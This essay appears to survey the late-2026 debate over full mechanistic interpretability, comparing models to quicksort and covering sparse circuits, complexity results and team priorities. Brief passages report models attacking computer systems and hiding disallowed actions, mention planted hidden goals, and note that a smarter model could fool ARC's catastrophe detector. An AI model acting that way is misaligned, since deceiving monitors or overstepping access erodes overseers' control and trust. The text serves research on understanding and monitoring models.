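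Gao also wants knowledge that will apply to future models, which may look very different from today's. People who fix software by toggling settings until it works don't know when it will break again, and Gao thinks the same is true of methods that make a model behave well for unknown reasons.

The DeepMind team doubts that long-term research makes much progress without intermediate tests, so it relies on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems expected in future models. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. The team is wary of research on tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to leading models.

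One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. There is less disagreement about future models, since even the sharpest critic in the comments on Gao's essay thinks many of the ambitious approaches are more likely to carry over to them.

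### How much an explanation has to cover

Full understanding has no exact definition, but Gao argues that researchers can measure progress towards it. One test replaces a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Another applies causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time.

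Gao cites the smaller circuits found in weight-sparse models as evidence of progress. The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while circuits in weight-sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao thinks this line of work could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the error of sparse autoencoders, and its members now consider this a mistake. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more by testing autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but in most cases they did not. The team wants to judge ambitious research by its results on tasks too.

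*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from the time of GPT-4, gives a reason the acceptable error may be very small. Suppose a crude model that uses only how common each word is has a loss of 7, an older language model has a loss of 2.1, and a newer one has a loss of 2.0. An explanation that recovers 98% of the newer model's advantage over the crude one has a loss of 2.1, the same as the older model, so it may leave out everything the newer model can do that the older one can't. One participant estimated that explanations of GPT-4 would have to recover about 99% of its advantage.

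The other participant doubted that an explanation has to reach 99%, because the important differences between two models may lie in a few places that researchers can study separately. Some of the lost performance may also come from the ablations rather than from errors in the explanation. But this participant's best example of a component explained on all kinds of text was an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of words already in the text. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30% to 40%.

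### The detail objection

Another commenter under Gao's essay argued that "full understanding" is either unattainable or not especially ambitious, depending on what it means. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is unattainable, because the world is very detailed and models absorb more of that detail than any person can hold.

A reader might instead look up the relevant part of the model for each question. But to be sure of the answer, they would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it. This is easy for quicksort. To show that it never loses an element, a reader checks every instruction that writes to the list, and the only one is a swap. In GPT-2, because of the backup heads, a reader would have to examine parts of the model that seem unrelated to the question.

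The remaining option is to seek strong evidence without certainty. The commenter used to be more optimistic, but now thinks that backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make this difficult in practice. The commenter sees little difference between this goal and the pragmatic one. The DeepMind team adds that leading models now call tools and work through many steps, so explaining one pass through the layers covers only part of what they do.

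The need to rule out hidden structure is the strongest part of this objection. Nobody holds a whole operating system in mind either, but its designers built barriers that stop one program from overwriting another's memory, so engineers can reason about each program separately. In a transformer, every layer adds to the same residual stream. To reason about its parts separately, researchers would have to discover some structure that isolates them in a similar way, or train models to have it.

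In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that such structure exists. People can understand a large database because its entries are organised. Features often form families too, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, or neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. Someone who understands the family doesn't have to study every member from scratch.

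The newest evidence for optimism is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. It revisits an image model that had helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata believes people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

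*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that short descriptions of a language model's neurons can predict when they activate. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), most neurons in the Goodfire study had only one role, and removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters finds the work well thought through but notes that nobody knows whether it applies to leading companies' models with unpublished designs. A 2.9% rise may also matter more than it sounds if small differences in loss separate one generation of models from the next.

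Even if we understood every neuron, we would still have to understand the connections between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the hope of reading a network as people read a program, with one description that holds in every context. It explains why a perfect list of features would not be enough. Features interact through a residual stream that has fewer dimensions than there are features, so some of them are connected only by accident. Two features that never occur together can have a strong connection that looks purposeful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens.

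If researchers could identify these accidental connections, they could remove them and interpret the rest. But a connection that is irrelevant in ordinary text may matter for an unusual input that activates both features. Removing it would simplify the description but omit the kind of structure that the detail objection is about.

### Compressing a complex system

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the size of leading models is an obstacle to understanding them. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short description also leaves out rare cases, where many of the risks are.

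Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with the field's record. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracing every molecule. Researchers would find patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them.

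The argument about size counts against a paragraph-long explanation of a large model, but quicksort doesn't have one either. Its code takes a few lines, while the proof, the analysis of its running time and the account of its worst cases take many pages, so understanding it didn't require making the program shorter. A full explanation of a language model could likewise be longer than its weights and still be useful, if it is organised well enough for people to navigate it.

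The point about rare cases is harder to answer, but it applies to top-down methods too. A pattern that usually corresponds to honesty is also a summary, and it may fail in unusual situations. In Olah's example of how a top-down search can mislead, a researcher looking for a dog-head detector in an image model may seem to find one a layer too early, because that layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head.

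*The limited upside of interpretability* raises the possibility that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their future state without running them. This would not rule out every kind of understanding. For example, there is no obvious shortcut for predicting each swap that quicksort will make on a long list, but people can prove that the list ends up in order.

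*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues against sceptics that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This is a good reason to keep trying but a weaker reason to expect a complete account, since biologists don't have one of any animal.

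### No specification, and a great many facts

Two requirements specify the right output of a sorting algorithm for every list. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a language model. The training loss only rewards a model for predicting text, including false text. Olah would like to establish that a model will never lie to people or manipulate them. But that claim is about the worst case on unfamiliar inputs, and perhaps only about "deliberate" failures, which nobody knows how to define.

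ARC proposes using a detector, built from AI systems, to label each output as catastrophic or not. This gives an exact specification, but it may be the wrong one, because a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

Without a specification, asking why a whole language model is correct has no clear meaning. People can still ask which steps the model takes, and why it is correct on tasks that have right answers, such as adding two numbers or closing a bracket. The quicksort standard therefore makes sense for parts of a model, even if it doesn't for the whole.

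Facts are a separate difficulty. A model that can name the capital of Burkina Faso must have stored the name, because no procedure could derive it. Ordinary programs keep data apart from the procedure that uses it, so people can understand quicksort without knowing what it is sorting. If language models are organised similarly, people could learn how a model looks up capitals without examining every capital it has stored.

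There is some evidence that one mechanism can serve many different facts. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe features that activate when a model can recall facts about the person or thing a text mentions. Changing these features can make the model invent an answer instead of replying that it doesn't know, or give that reply to a simple question.

Other skills, possibly including arithmetic, may not separate so neatly. The dialogue about GPT-4 discusses neurons that respond to French text. A model has several such neurons, so each probably does something more specific, and the label "French" may leave out most of what makes the neuron useful. If a skill consists of thousands of such specifics, there may be no short procedure to extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point in 2018. He argued that if simple rules could decide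 whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

Even if the stored material could be cleanly separated from the algorithm that retrieves it, the material would still matter for safety, because someone could understand perfectly how a model retrieves what it has learned without knowing whether it has learned something dangerous.

### What complexity theory rules out

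Where a model does contain short procedures, someone still has to find them. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how hard this is for networks of ordinary layers. A typical problem is to find the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network. A network with 40 components has about a trillion possible circuits, and each additional component doubles the number.

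They proved that many problems of this kind are intractable, meaning that no method can solve them for every network in a reasonable time unless some widely held assumptions about computation are false. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

Some less demanding problems are easy, such as finding a circuit that preserves the output for a given input and has at least one component whose removal would change that output. A researcher can put the components in any order and test whether the first half is enough. If it is, the next test uses fewer components; if not, it uses more. Repeated halving finds a k for which the first k components are enough and the first k − 1 are not. For 1,000 components this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit needs its kth component, but it may be much larger than necessary.

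These proofs are about the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier. Similarly, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly, but Foley and Hoare were able to prove that quicksort does because Hoare had designed it with a clear structure. The results of Adolfi and colleagues rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit, but they leave open whether training produces networks with enough structure to make the search practical. Developers can also train networks to be easier to search, as Gao's group does.

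### Explanations that no person can read

Human memory does not limit ARC's approach, because an algorithm rather than a person would read its explanations of a network. ARC expects large networks to contain structures far too complex for anyone to understand fully, and would describe them in a formal language.

ARC wants these estimates for training in which one process searches for situations where the detector is most likely to label the model's output as catastrophic, while another trains the model to make such outputs less likely. Both processes depend on estimates of very small probabilities. Building the explanation during training would roughly double the compute required, which ARC considers acceptable.

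If this worked, it would provide something like the part of quicksort's analysis that gives its average running time, but most of the rest would be missing. Developers would understand how the estimate was made without understanding the model itself. They might learn that the model fails once in a billion cases without learning what is wrong with it. They could not explain why it usually succeeds, or redesign its procedure the way programmers turned quicksort into introsort.

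They would also have to trust the results. Olah compares interpretability done by AI to the proof of the four-colour theorem, which computers completed and no person can take in. He admits that he dislikes such explanations partly for aesthetic reasons, but he also worries about relying on AI to audit AI, because the audit might fail in the same cases as other safety measures. A proof checker could verify a compact proof about a network, but ARC's estimates would lack that guarantee.

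### Where the teams stand in late 2026

Full understanding used to be the main long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. It now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

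Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers need ways to monitor it from the activations. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Someone has to investigate why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, using one linear map per layer. Researchers can use it to see which concepts are present without tracing the circuits that produced them. Anthropic still does some work on reading weights, such as Turner and colleagues' study of accidental connections, published in August 2026.

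The DeepMind team calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not claim that ambitious research is useless or should stop. But it thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on safety problems in current models.

Gao's group at OpenAI has done some of the most ambitious work, though Gao presented the essay as a personal opinion, not the team's position. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
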